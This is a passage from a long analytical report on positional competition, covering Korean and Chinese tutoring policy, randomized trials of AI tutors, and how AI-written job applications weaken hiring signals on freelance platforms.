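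His model of the contest makes the cancelling-out explicit. A child's score is

score = a + θ log h(x) + g(e) + ε

where a stands for family advantages, h(x) for the skill that productive education x creates, g(e) for the points that purely positional effort e adds, and ε for luck. The number θ sets how much skill counts in the score. A child gets a preferred job if her score reaches a cutoff, and the cutoff settles wherever it must for the number of successful children to equal the number of jobs. If every family buys enough positional effort to add five points, the cutoff rises by five points and the same children succeed. No single family can move the cutoff, so each has a reason to buy. The positional share of this effort is exactly 1, as it was for the ten contestants with a fixed prize. Productive education pushes up the cutoff too, but the child keeps the skill.

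Korea's recent experience with medical schools suggests that creating more places may not ease competition. The schools had admitted 3,058 students a year for almost two decades. In February 2024 the government announced 2,000 additional places, and people who had already left high school rushed to sit the entrance exam again. They made up 31 per cent of registrants, and their number was the highest since 2004. Dongwoo Kim notes that 89 academies were soon advertising medical-track courses for children in elementary school. The government later restored the old intake for 2026. In the ten-person contest the number of competitors was fixed, but a larger prize can attract people who would otherwise have stayed out.

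### When richer families spend less

Spending on tutoring is an arms race only if families react to one another. This is hard to show because neighbours who have similar incomes or worry about the same exam may spend similar amounts anyway. Kim and colleagues used hagwon curfews to study the problem. All Korean provinces made hagwons close by midnight, and between 2009 and 2015 some provinces changed the closing time to 10 or 11 p.m.

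The 10 p.m. curfew reduced spending per pupil among the top 15 per cent of earners by roughly 9 to 14 per cent, depending on the estimation method. Poorer children rarely attended tutoring that late, so the curfew should hardly have affected them directly, but their families also spent less. When the rich cut their spending by 10 per cent, families in the lower half of the income distribution cut the share of household expenditure they spent on tutoring by about half a percentage point, from an average of about 6 per cent.

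This estimate is fragile. Provinces tended to change their curfews at around the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the curfews from that of other events in those years. Once the researchers allow for differences between years, the effect on poorer families is no longer statistically significant. Curfews might also have affected those families in another way, for example if a hagwon that lost its late classes rearranged its earlier ones. *Priced In or Bet On?* (2026), a study of tutoring and housing in Seoul, cites a finding by Choi and Choi that the curfews did not reduce the hours or money that families spent on tutoring, especially for high-school students. Kim and colleagues studied middle-school pupils, so the two results may be compatible, but curfews are clearly not a very effective way to limit tutoring.

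An experiment in China gives better evidence that parents react to one another. In *Parents’ Biased Beliefs and Competitive Investments in Education*, Jiang and Yuan (2026) studied 819 parents of fifth- and sixth-graders at a group of private schools. They told some parents, chosen at random, how many hours of tutoring pupils in an older year had taken, and told some of these parents that everyone else would receive the same information. A month later, parents in this last group reported 0.46 more hours of maths tutoring a week than parents who had been told nothing, a large increase given that the average was just under one hour. Parents who received the figures but did not know that others would see them reported an increase of 0.26 hours, though this result is less certain.

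Most of the increase came from families who had been buying less than average. Parents also responded more strongly when they expected others to respond, which is how an arms race escalates. The sample came from a single school group, parents reported their own hours, and more than a quarter of them did not answer the final survey. Still, the random assignment makes the result more convincing than the curfew estimate. In an earlier survey at the same schools, over two-thirds of parents had said that their child's needs determined what they spent and that other parents did not influence it.

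### Taxes and lotteries

If each family's spending pushes others to spend more, a tax on tutoring could leave parents better off. Kim and colleagues built a model of Korean families to find out how large the tax should be. Parents in the model get satisfaction from log(h − χH), where h is their own child's human capital (the skills that will determine her wage), H is the average among the top 15 per cent of children, and χ measures how much the comparison matters. When H rises, parents are less satisfied with a given h and an extra unit of it matters more, so they spend more. They chose χ partly to match the spillover Kim and colleagues estimated from the curfews, so uncertainty in that estimate carries over to the model's results.

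Setting χ to zero removes parents' concern with status from the model. Fertility then rises by 28 per cent, from 1.92 children per family to 2.45, because parents no longer feel obliged to spend so much on each child. The poorest fifth of parents cut education spending per child, as a share of income, by 63 per cent, and the richest fifth by 38 per cent. No government can remove this concern, but it can tax private education and pay a child allowance. The best combination in the model is a tax of about 22 per cent and an allowance of 61 dollars a month for each child, which together raise fertility by 11 per cent and cut education spending by 39 per cent. Today's parents gain, but later generations have less human capital, produce less and are worse off on average.

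That loss follows from the researchers' assumption that education spending builds human capital, so it isn't evidence that tutoring teaches anything. If tutoring were purely positional, a tax could remove 39 per cent of the spending and leave the next generation just as skilled. The researchers acknowledge that if exam preparation improves only test-taking, cutting it need not harm anyone later. Their result is still useful for showing what is at stake. To the extent that tutoring does teach, a tax that reduces competitive spending also makes children less skilled, and a government can't tell from the amount of spending how much skill would be lost.

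The source of the competition also matters. When Kim and colleagues replaced the concern for status in their model with a limited number of college places, an education tax still reduced spending but left fertility almost unchanged. The tax weakened the competition but also made education more expensive, and the two effects on the cost of a child roughly cancelled out. Similarly, in Dongwoo Kim's model, an education tax hardly affects fertility once the government returns the revenue to families, even if the tax is a hypothetical one that falls only on the positional part of education spending.

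He proposes awarding the preferred jobs by lottery. Positional effort then brings no advantage, so families stop paying for it, and couples have 0.24 more children on average. Some well-prepared people lose jobs they would have done well, but output per unit of labour falls by only 0.7 per cent. The richest fifth of households are worse off, because their money buys better odds under the present system. The small fall in output depends heavily on his finding that tutoring has almost no measurable return. If the exam contest makes pupils learn more than he could detect, a lottery would reduce output by more than he estimates.

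### China's tutoring ban

*The High Cost of Education in China*, from Stanford's SCCEI, reports that lower-income households in China spend 56.8 per cent of their income on their children's education, compared with 10.6 per cent for higher-income households. In July 2021 the government tried to stop competitive spending on education with a policy called "Double Reduction", which limited homework and banned for-profit academic tutoring for pupils in grades 1 to 9. It also banned academic tutoring at weekends and during holidays.

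The legal supply of tutoring collapsed. Official figures show that 94 per cent of academic tutoring institutions had gone by the end of June 2022. In *The Economic Toll of China's Tutoring Ban*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate that the policy eliminated more than three million job openings within four months. But the ban did not increase the number of places at good schools and universities. In the city where Jiang and Yuan ran their experiment, only 45 per cent of pupils went on to an academic high school in 2022, and the rest had a much lower chance of reaching a selective university.

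National surveys suggest that many families stopped buying tutoring. Wei (2024), in *减负政策的短期效果评估*, a short-term evaluation from Peking University, used a household survey covering most of China's provinces. The proportion of schoolchildren receiving academic tutoring outside school fell from 36.1 per cent in 2017 to 13.5 per cent in 2023. More than half of that drop came before the ban, as the figure was about 24 per cent in 2019. Wei estimates that the ban lowered participation by 6.2 percentage points. The only income group with a clear fall was the one between the 60th and 80th percentiles. Pang, Xue and Xiao (2024), in *The Impact of the “Double Reduction” Policy on the Participation and Expenditure*, used another large national survey and found a fall among families of low and middle social status, but not among those of high status.

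Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of China's Double Reduction Policy*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They surveyed about 10,000 mothers online in late 2023 and asked them to recall each year since 2019. They measured how strictly each city enforced the policy by counting official documents and news articles that mentioned things such as undercover visits, blacklists and violations. Compared with children in the cities with the least enforcement, children in stricter cities became 2 to 6.6 percentage points more likely to have tutoring, and their families spent 18 to 62 per cent more on it. The growth was mainly in individual lessons, which are harder to police than classes. Families in the poorest quarter did not buy more, and their children fell in the class rankings, even though the parents spent more time helping with schoolwork.

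The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Wei compares tutoring before and after the ban, while Liu and colleagues compare the change in strict cities with the change in lenient ones. If tutoring fell by ten points in lenient cities and by five in strict ones, both studies could be right. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the mothers in the online survey also reported more tutoring overall in 2023 than in 2019. But they were describing the same children at both dates, and children are more likely to have a tutor at 13 than at nine.

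The samples differ too. Mothers who answer online questionnaires are more urban and better educated than average. In the online survey, 37 per cent had studied beyond senior high school, against 13 per cent in a national panel used for comparison. Such families could most easily find and afford a private teacher. The mothers may also misremember what they had paid four years earlier. In the household surveys, parents may not tell an interviewer about illegal lessons.

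Another problem with the enforcement measure is that officials may send more inspectors to cities where illegal tutoring is flourishing, and journalists may write more about it there. Strict enforcement and heavy tutoring would then go together even if enforcement did not cause the tutoring. Liu and colleagues show that strict and lenient cities followed similar paths in 2019 and 2020, which is reassuring about the period before the ban but can't rule out this problem afterwards. When they repeated the analysis with the national panel, the results mostly pointed the same way but were not statistically significant, perhaps because the panel contained only about 1,400 suitable children in 2022.

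Total participation probably fell, and the national surveys are the better guide to that, while the online survey is more informative about how determined families got around the ban. Class rankings are positional, so if one child moves up, another must move down. The online survey's finding that poor children lost ground in the rankings is important, but it doesn't show that they learned less than before. For the same reason, the lack of any average effect on rankings doesn't show whether tutoring helps children learn.

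The studies agree that the families with the most money kept their access to tutoring. In a 2022 survey by Yu Hui, reported in Caixin Global's *Policies to Level Education Playing Field Backfire, Study Finds* (2024), nearly 90 per cent of parents said they would not give up academic tutoring. *Parental heuristics and demand for private tutoring* (2025) describes parents who kept buying it through hidden channels at higher prices. Competition also moved into housing. *Priced In or Bet On?* cites evidence that the restrictions raised property values in districts with good schools, where poorer families can afford homes even less easily than lessons. China had already tried milder measures between 2005 and 2018, and Peking University's *Double-Reduction Policy Yet to Work Magic* (2023) reports that they failed to lower household spending significantly and widened the gap in what families invested.

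Some of the money went into learning tablets. Caixin Global's *Are AI-Powered Learning Gadgets Ready* (2024) reports that Chinese families bought 4.7 million of them in 2023 and that the tutoring ban had lifted demand. By 2025 sales had reached 6.3 million, worth 19.9 billion yuan, or about 3,150 yuan each, according to Caixin Global's *From Cram Schools to Smart Tablets, AI Fuels China's New Edtech Boom* (2026). Newer models can hold a spoken conversation and adapt lessons to the child. The same article cites an industry report which found that families had shifted spending from tutoring centres towards learning at home, without reducing their total spending on education. The ban only partly explains the growth in tablet sales, since the wider market for educational gadgets was already worth 25 billion yuan in 2020 and better AI has since made the devices more attractive.

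### What carries over to AI

AI tutoring can raise admission cutoffs just as hagwons do. If an AI tutor adds 20 points to every applicant's score, a university's cutoff rises by 20 points too, because higher scores don't create more places. The applicants still keep any chemistry they have learned, and trials can measure how much AI tutors teach.

A hagwon lesson takes an hour of a teacher's time, which somebody has to pay for, while another hour with an AI tutor costs very little. Families could therefore waste far less money on competing, and the gap between 662,000 and 192,000 won a month need not reappear in the same form. But studying would still take up the pupil's own time. A Korean teenager who no longer had to travel to a hagwon would save several hours a week, and the Chinese experiment suggests that her parents might want her to spend them practising if they heard that her classmates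 were doing so. Richer families can also hire a human tutor in addition to the AI, as some Chinese families did when cheaper classes disappeared.

A low price weakens the usual remedies. A 22 per cent tax on a subscription costing 20 dollars a month would add 4.40 dollars, which is unlikely to deter many parents. A ban would be harder to enforce than China's, which could target companies with premises and licences. It would also take away much more. A hagwon course is of little use to a pupil after the exam it prepares her for, but the AI model that drills her in algebra can also explain a medical letter to her grandmother or help her father fix a boiler. Those benefits don't shrink when other families have the same help.

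Changing the contest avoids that drawback. A university could choose by lottery among all applicants above a reasonable standard. Practice beyond that standard would then gain them nothing, and everyone could keep using AI for everything else. Governments could also try to improve the less coveted schools and jobs, so that less depends on winning. Adding places at the top is riskier, as the rush for Korea's medical schools showed. Universities could at least still use supervised exams without AI to assess what each applicant knows, which homework and application essays no longer reliably show.

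## Whether AI tutors raise learning, and for whom

A good tutor works out why a pupil got a question wrong, explains the step she missed and picks the next question to suit her. Tutoring programmes raise test scores by about 0.3 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how spread out scores are) on average, which *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) ranks among the largest gains from anything schools have tried. A gain of 0.1 SD moves a middle-ranked student up about four places in a hundred. Intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year, so a cheap AI tutor might give every child what mostly richer families have been able to afford.

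For that to happen, pupils must know more when they later sit a test without AI, and the weakest pupils must gain at least as much as the strongest. The evidence that pupils learn more is fairly encouraging, though the gains are smaller than those from human tutors. Trial results conflict on whether the weakest pupils gain as much as the strongest.

### Tests without AI

A trial in Turkey shows why it matters that pupils are tested without AI. According to Knowledge at Wharton, nearly 1,000 high-school students practised maths in three groups. One used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT; another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers; and the third used only textbooks and other ordinary materials. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that during practice the GPT Base group scored 48 per cent higher than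 the third group, and the GPT Tutor group 127 per cent higher. On a later exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the third group, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the third group.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) explains that students used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". The trial used GPT-4, which is now an old model, but a stronger model would only give students better answers to copy. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm to learning, but although its users scored much higher in practice, they did no better in the exam. A parent who sees better homework after buying an AI tutor therefore can't conclude that the child has learned more.

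Other trials have found some learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports an experiment with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five British schools. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or an online chat. The chat was with either a human tutor or LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, and a human tutor checked every LearnLM message before the student saw it. Students who had chatted with LearnLM then got the first question of the next topic right 66.2 per cent of the time, compared with 60.7 per cent after a human chat and 56.2 per cent after a hint.

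LearnLM's lead over the human tutors could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Its lead over the hints is much less likely to be due to chance. But the experiment tested a model and a person working together. The tutors approved about three quarters of the model's drafts with almost no changes. When they did step in, they most often adjusted the pace before the model's persistent questions exasperated the student.

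*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest test of what AI adds. More than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, used the same maths practice program for one class period, either with or without an AI tutor, and took a short test about a week later. Those with AI got through fewer questions but needed fewer attempts to reach a correct answer after a mistake. Half the pupils, chosen at random, also had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Among these pupils, those with AI did about three percentage points better on the test question that matched the first exercise they had practised.

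That gain is only marginally significant and comes from a single session. The explanation is still plausible, because pupils have more reason to understand the help they get when they must solve the next question alone than when they can skip ahead.

### Longer trials in ordinary schools

Oreopoulos and Low ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in the same district. The pupils were below grade level in maths and already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions and withholds answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools also included some kind of practice software.

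Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 0.06 SD a year over the two-year trial and 0.08 SD in the second year, enough to move an average pupil up two or three percentiles. The 0.06 SD gain is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Both figures include pupils who had since left the remedial sessions. For those who took part throughout the second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD. The licence cost about $15 per pupil a year. The software is cheap for the gain it produces, but intensive human tutoring produces annual gains of 0.2 to 0.4 SD, so a family that can pay for a human tutor still gets more.

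The AI may have contributed little of this gain. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found gains of about 0.005 SD per hour of practice on average, and nearly 0.009 SD in classrooms that used the time most efficiently. The new trial's estimate of 0.007 SD per hour falls between the two. Pupils who mastered more skills improved more, but among pupils who mastered the same number, those who chatted more with Khanmigo did no better.

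Most pupils made little use of Khanmigo. In the second year, 96 per cent tried it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days she practised and in 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, replies such as "idk" and requests for things like jokes. The trial is therefore good evidence for structured practice but weak evidence about what an AI tutor can do for a pupil who uses it properly.

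A larger effect appeared in Sierra Leone. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by the LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 classrooms at 12 schools. Half the classrooms, chosen at random, used the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned these lessons and wrote the opening prompts. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, then discussed what they had learned as a class. Scores rose by 0.258 SD compared with ordinary lessons, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.027 to 0.488 SD.

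Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini. A more serious limitation is that the Gemini classes also had pair work, new devices and specially prepared lessons, any of which could have helped. In Tennessee, many of the comparison pupils also had software, which would make any measured gain smaller. The tests also differed, with half the questions in Sierra Leone covering material taught during the trial. Such questions tend to show larger gains than a general maths test.

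### Weak and strong students

In Sierra Leone, the pupils who were already good at maths gained most. The effect was 0.195 SD larger for each additional SD in a pupil's starting score. A trial in Taiwan suggests the opposite. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 770 students at ten high schools in Taipei who took a five-month course in Python, a programming language. Every student had the same chatbot, which was supposed to withhold answers until they had made a serious attempt. A randomly chosen half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm used each student's code edits and conversations with the chatbot to estimate what they had mastered and set the difficulty of the next problem.

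The students with personalised problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam with no devices allowed. The gain went mainly to beginners and to students at less selective schools.

| Trial | Gain for those who started lower | Gain for those who started higher |
|---|---|---|
| *Teaching with Gemini* | 0.055 SD (one SD below average in maths) | 0.445 SD (one SD above average) |
| Chung and colleagues, by experience | 0.215 SD (beginners) | 0.008 SD (some Python already) |
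| Chung and colleagues, by school | 0.173 SD (less selective) | 0.039 SD (more selective) |

The two trials conflict less than they appear to in the table, because a beginner in Python isn't necessarily a weak student, while a 13-year-old who is behind in maths has usually been struggling for years. According to The Hechinger Report, the Taiwanese students had volunteered for the course, and many were highly motivated and had highly educated parents. The comparison between schools is more relevant to students who are behind, but the margins of error for the two kinds of school overlap widely, as do those for beginners and experienced students.

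The trials also measured different things. Chung and colleagues compared two ways of running an AI tutor and had no group without one, so their figures can't show who gains from having a chatbot. The figures do suggest that design affects who benefits. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Chung said that students often don't know what to ask, and won't benefit from an AI tutor if they can't formulate the right question. A student who knows some algebra can say which step confuses her. Choosing problems for students removes part of that difficulty, which would help beginners most.

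The team in Sierra Leone suspects that low motivation, poor reading and unfamiliarity with computers held weaker pupils back. Their data count against reading as the main cause, since pupils who read English poorly gained about as much from Gemini as better readers. The effect was slightly negative in grade 7 and clearly positive in grade 8, so part of stronger pupils' apparent advantage may reflect a difference between the grades. This is hard to determine because the study had only 16 grade 7 classrooms.

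In the Khanmigo trial, Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable difference in Khanmigo's effect by pupils' starting scores or by their eligibility for free or reduced-price school meals. However, they could rule out only large differences, and nearly all the pupils started out behind.

The Sierra Leone and Taiwan reports also convert their gains into extra schooling, 1.2 to 1.7 years in Sierra Leone and six to nine months in Taiwan. These figures sound more impressive than the test results because pupils typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.3 SD in a school year. Chung told The Hechinger Report that her conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

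### Who uses an AI tutor when nobody makes them

Pupils who need the most help tend to use an AI tutor least when its use is optional. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of an AI reading tutor with 355 elementary-school pupils in the United States. Schools or after-school clubs were supposed to set aside at least two half-hour sessions a week. Among pupils who worked without a human helper, 61 per cent in one district and 53 per cent in the other ever used the program. They averaged about two minutes a week in the first district and five in the second, although the provider said that benefits usually begin at 30. The pupils who used it were more likely to be high achievers and less likely to receive special education.

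The other pupils had a human helper who encouraged them but did not teach reading. The helpers raised average use by one minute a week in one district and four in the other. Reading scores did not improve in either district, which is unsurprising given how little extra reading the pupils did.

Take-up is even lower when a tool is not part of the school day. *Teaching with Gemini* cites evidence that voluntary use of new tools is often around 5 per cent. Oreopoulos and Low cite research showing that the median American user of Khan Academy practises for only a few hours a year, and that better-off families are more likely to claim optional educational help. A free AI tutor that pupils can use at home could therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children.

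Building the tool into lessons largely solves the problem of take-up. In Sierra Leone, where teachers ran the sessions, 69 per cent of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the intended 12 hours. But pupils who spent the same time on it did not all gain the same amount, as the results for weaker pupils showed. In Tennessee, the remedial sessions got pupils to practise for about half an hour a week but did not get them to talk to Khanmigo. Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in January 2026, but the share of exercise sessions in which pupils sent a message did not change detectably. It has since redesigned the program so that Khanmigo joins in during practice without pupils having to ask.

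Human tutors may be better than software at engaging pupils who don't ask for help. In *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles*, Gurung, Thomas and colleagues (2026) followed 635 pupils at an American middle school who practised maths with IXL, software that adjusts questions to each pupil. The pupils used the software alone in the autumn, and remote human tutors joined by video in the spring. The tutors checked in on pupils with below-median scores, while the others had to ask for help. Test scores grew 61 per cent more than with the software alone. The weakest pupils seemed to gain most from tutors who approached them, although this result is uncertain. Every pupil got human help in the spring, so other changes during the year could explain part of the improvement.

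If weaker pupils mainly need someone to keep them working, that supervision is the expensive part of tutoring, and cheap software doesn't make it less scarce. Richer parents can pay for it or provide it themselves. A school can't do the same for every child, but it can direct the adults it has towards the pupils least likely to ask for help and rely more on software for the others.

### Higher scores and higher rank

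All of these trials measured how much students learned, and a student can learn more without moving ahead of anyone. Oreopoulos and Low also report the Khanmigo result as a gain of 1.3 national percentile ranks per term. This gain need not be positional, even though it is stated as a rank, because the test's publisher compares each pupil with a national sample it has already tested. Every pupil in Tennessee could rise against that sample without anyone falling.

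Competition for a fixed number of university places is different, because an applicant's gain from an AI tutor depends on how many others have one. Suppose 1,000 applicants compete for 100 places, a single exam decides who gets in, and scores follow a bell curve. An AI tutor raises its user's score by 0.15 SD, the gain in the Taiwan trial. If one randomly chosen applicant has the tutor, her chance of a place rises from 10 per cent to 12.9 per cent. If half the applicants have it, their chance is 11.3 per cent and everyone else's falls to 8.7 per cent. If all of them have it, the cutoff rises by 0.15 SD and everyone's chance is 10 per cent again.

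The tutor's positional share is 1 if its benefit is measured in places. It is 0 if the benefit is measured in knowledge, provided that a student learns as much when her rivals also have the tutor. Which measure matters depends on the decision. A family choosing whether to pay for the tutor before the exam may care mostly about the place, while a government deciding whether to fund it for everyone should count what students learn.

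Uneven gains complicate this, because a student can learn more and still fall further behind. In Sierra Leone, a pupil who started one SD below average gained 0.055 SD, while one who started one SD above gained 0.445 SD. If they later compete for the same school place, the weaker pupil will be 0.39 SD further behind than she would have been after ordinary lessons, even though she knows more. The Taiwanese pattern would instead bring beginners closer to experienced students, but it would change who gets a place only if some beginners overtook them.

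None of the trials could measure a positional loss. That would require data on outcomes such as admissions and, following the design of the French job-counselling experiment, a comparison with places where nobody had the tutor. The trials in Britain, Turkey and Sierra Leone measured only performance on questions and tests, and in Sierra Leone the classes without Gemini were in the same schools as those with it.

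The Khanmigo trial came closest to testing this. Because some schools had one treated grade and others had two, Oreopoulos and Low could check whether pupils in the untreated grades did worse where more of their schoolmates had the program. The estimate was negative, but the margin of error easily included zero. Even a clearly negative estimate would not have shown a positional effect, since a schoolmate's improvement can't by itself lower anyone's place on a fixed national scale. It might have meant, for example, that teachers had shifted their attention to the treated grades.

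The Taiwan trial came closest in its stakes, because the course led to a certificate that students could use in college applications. Anyone who finished the homework and passed the exam could earn one, so one student's success did not prevent another's. College places are limited, though, and the trial did not follow students through admissions. Even if it had, it would still have needed schools where no student had personalised problems, for comparison.

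An education authority could copy the French design with an AI tutor, as long as each district fills its own selective schools. The number of places would fix the average admission rate, so the useful results would be who got in, how much they knew and how long they had studied. The Taiwanese students with personalised problems completed about as many problems as the others, but The Hechinger Report says they spent about an hour on each part of the course, compared with half an hour or less. The extra time may be worthwhile for a student who wants to learn Python, but it gains her nothing if she only wants the college place and her rivals study for just as long.

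## Job applications and bargaining, where AI users compete

A vacancy usually goes to one applicant, and every dollar a buyer saves by haggling is a dollar the seller doesn't get, so the gains from AI should be at least as positional here as anywhere else. They mostly are, although stronger AI may also help people find trades they would otherwise have missed. Competition in hiring also causes harm that the ten-person contest left out, because employers can learn less from AI-written applications about who can do the job.

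### How a letter worked as a signal

Employers rely on signals because they don't hire on price alone. The economist Judd Kessler points out in Knowledge at Wharton that firms don't keep lowering the salary until only one person applies. They choose among many candidates, sometimes 250 or more, and they can't try them all out.

Tailored letters helped employers choose because they took longer to write for applicants who were less suited to the job. Suppose a freelance job is worth $200 to whoever wins it, and a tailored letter raises an applicant's chance from 2 to 7 per cent, so the letter is worth $10. A programmer who has built similar websites can read the brief and explain her plan in 15 minutes, and she values that time at $5. Someone who barely understands the brief would need 45 minutes, worth $15. The first applicant writes the letter, and the second sends the same paragraph he sends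 everyone. An employer who favours tailored letters therefore tends to get the better programmer, even if she doesn't care about prose. Spence explained the value of degrees to employers in the same way.

Now suppose a tool writes either applicant's letter in seconds. Both send tailored letters, so the employer can no longer use the letters to tell the applicants apart, and she stops favouring tailored ones. The strong programmer saves 15 minutes, but her letter no longer helps her stand out.

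In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this pattern in coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a bid. They used an AI model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. Before AI writing tools spread, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her bid by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailored proposals, because they reflected effort, and workers who made the effort were more likely to finish the job.

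After AI writing tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailored proposals stopped predicting whether a worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort.

### A simulated market without letters

Many other things changed when AI arrived, including the work employers wanted done, so Galdin and Silbert built a structural model to isolate the effect of losing the signal. They fitted it to data from before AI and calculated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. In this simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19 per cent less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

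Losing information makes hiring more random, and here it also favours weaker workers, partly because employers who can't see ability give more weight to price. More able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs of taking on a job, perhaps because they have better alternatives, so the lowest bids come disproportionately from weaker workers.

The average wage falls by 5 per cent. Workers' total surplus, which is what they earn minus the cost of doing the work and applying for it, falls by 4 per cent. Employers gain or lose little because lower pay makes up for weaker workers. Surplus across the whole market falls by about 1 per cent. This loss is small given how much hiring changes, partly because the weaker workers who get the jobs also have lower costs.

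A single applicant with a writing tool would gain, but workers as a group lose when everyone has one, so the positional share is above 1. In the ten-person contest, a share above 1 came from a fee that everyone paid without gaining anything. In this market, workers are worse off on average even though nobody spends anything on writing. The weakest workers, however, do better than before, at the expense of the people employers would have preferred to hire.

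### What happened on the platform

Freelancer.com launched its letter-writing tool in April 2023 for workers on membership plans costing $8.95 a month or more. It produced a letter with one click, and employers couldn't see who had used it. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined more than 5 million applications to over 100,000 jobs, and measured tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job description. They compared workers with and without access to the tool, before and after the launch.

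Access to the tool clearly made letters more tailored, especially for workers who had previously sent generic ones. It also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, from about 7.4 to 7.8 per cent. Cui and colleagues call the callback result suggestive. It is shaky because it assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the tool, and it doesn't hold under small departures from that assumption.

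They are more confident that tailoring became a weaker signal. Its link to callbacks weakened by 52 per cent, and its link to job offers disappeared. Employers who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't.

The link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback weakened by 70 per cent for letters written with the tool, and by 36 per cent for letters written without it. A freelancer who still wrote her own proposals therefore gained less from tailoring them because other people had stopped writing theirs. This is a positional externality in real hiring decisions, although some of the letters counted as written without the tool may have been written with ChatGPT, which the platform's records don't capture.

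Meanwhile, the proportion of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a completed project didn't change, and neither did wages. If the tool won its users more callbacks, those callbacks probably came at other applicants' expense, which would make the positional share close to 1. If it didn't, its users had no gain for other applicants' losses to offset.

The stable wages can be reconciled with the 5 per cent fall in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, because the simulation removes the signal completely, while the platform's tool wrote only about 17 per cent of letters in the five months Cui and colleagues studied. Stable totals also don't show who got the jobs, because a project counts as one hire whether a strong or weak programmer gets it. The steady completion rate is some evidence against a large fall in the ability of those hired. Nobody has yet directly observed the shift from the top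 fifth to the bottom fifth.

### Better letters without more interviews

Even an applicant who is the only one using AI may gain little from a better letter. For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues recruited 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities in the Netherlands to write applications for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank and VodafoneZiggo. Some students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the relevant firm graded each application without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

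Students with ChatGPT wrote application letters that scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, and the weakest letters improved most. But recruiters were not detectably more inclined to interview these students. ChatGPT mainly improved openings and closings, while recruiters cared most about clarity and the applicant's reasons for wanting the job. It cut spelling and grammar mistakes by more than a third, but it also used longer words, which made the letters harder to read. Students asked it for help with the section on motivation, without much success.

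With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on interviews. It also took place in spring 2024 with the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, and today's models write much better. Still, the recruiters could recommend as many interviews as they liked, so the comparison comes close to measuring the lone-adopter gain. The result raises the possibility, often overlooked in discussions of arms races, that this gain is zero and applicants who use AI only save time.

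In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters. When they knew which ones had AI help, they gave higher marks to the best letters written without it. Otherwise, their guesses about which writers had used AI were no better than chance. A good writer would therefore benefit from labelling her letter as her own work, but everyone else could use the same label. Abbas Nejad and colleagues use a model to estimate that weaker signals could reduce the efficiency of the labour market by up to 0.8 per cent, close to Galdin and Silbert's figure.

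### Whether past reviews favour established workers

As letters became less informative, employers on Freelancer.com relied more on workers' track records. Cui and colleagues found that a worker's chance of a callback became 22 per cent more strongly linked to her reputation score, which summarises past reviews.

This should favour incumbents. A newcomer without reviews could once compensate by spending an hour on an excellent proposal, but that hour now helps her less. Each job also earns a review that helps to win the next one, so an advantage based on reviews can last for years. The workers who could use the tool were already more established, with higher reputation scores and about nine times as many applications in each week they were active.

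Cui and colleagues suggest that newcomers could be harmed, but they did not measure this. They found no detectable increase in the link between reputation and job offers, so the change may have affected who got a conversation more than who got the work.

Reviews are also a poor replacement for letters. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation and workers' other visible characteristics account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. But they infer ability from the proposals, so reviews may still reveal other things that matter to an employer, such as whether a worker is pleasant to deal with.

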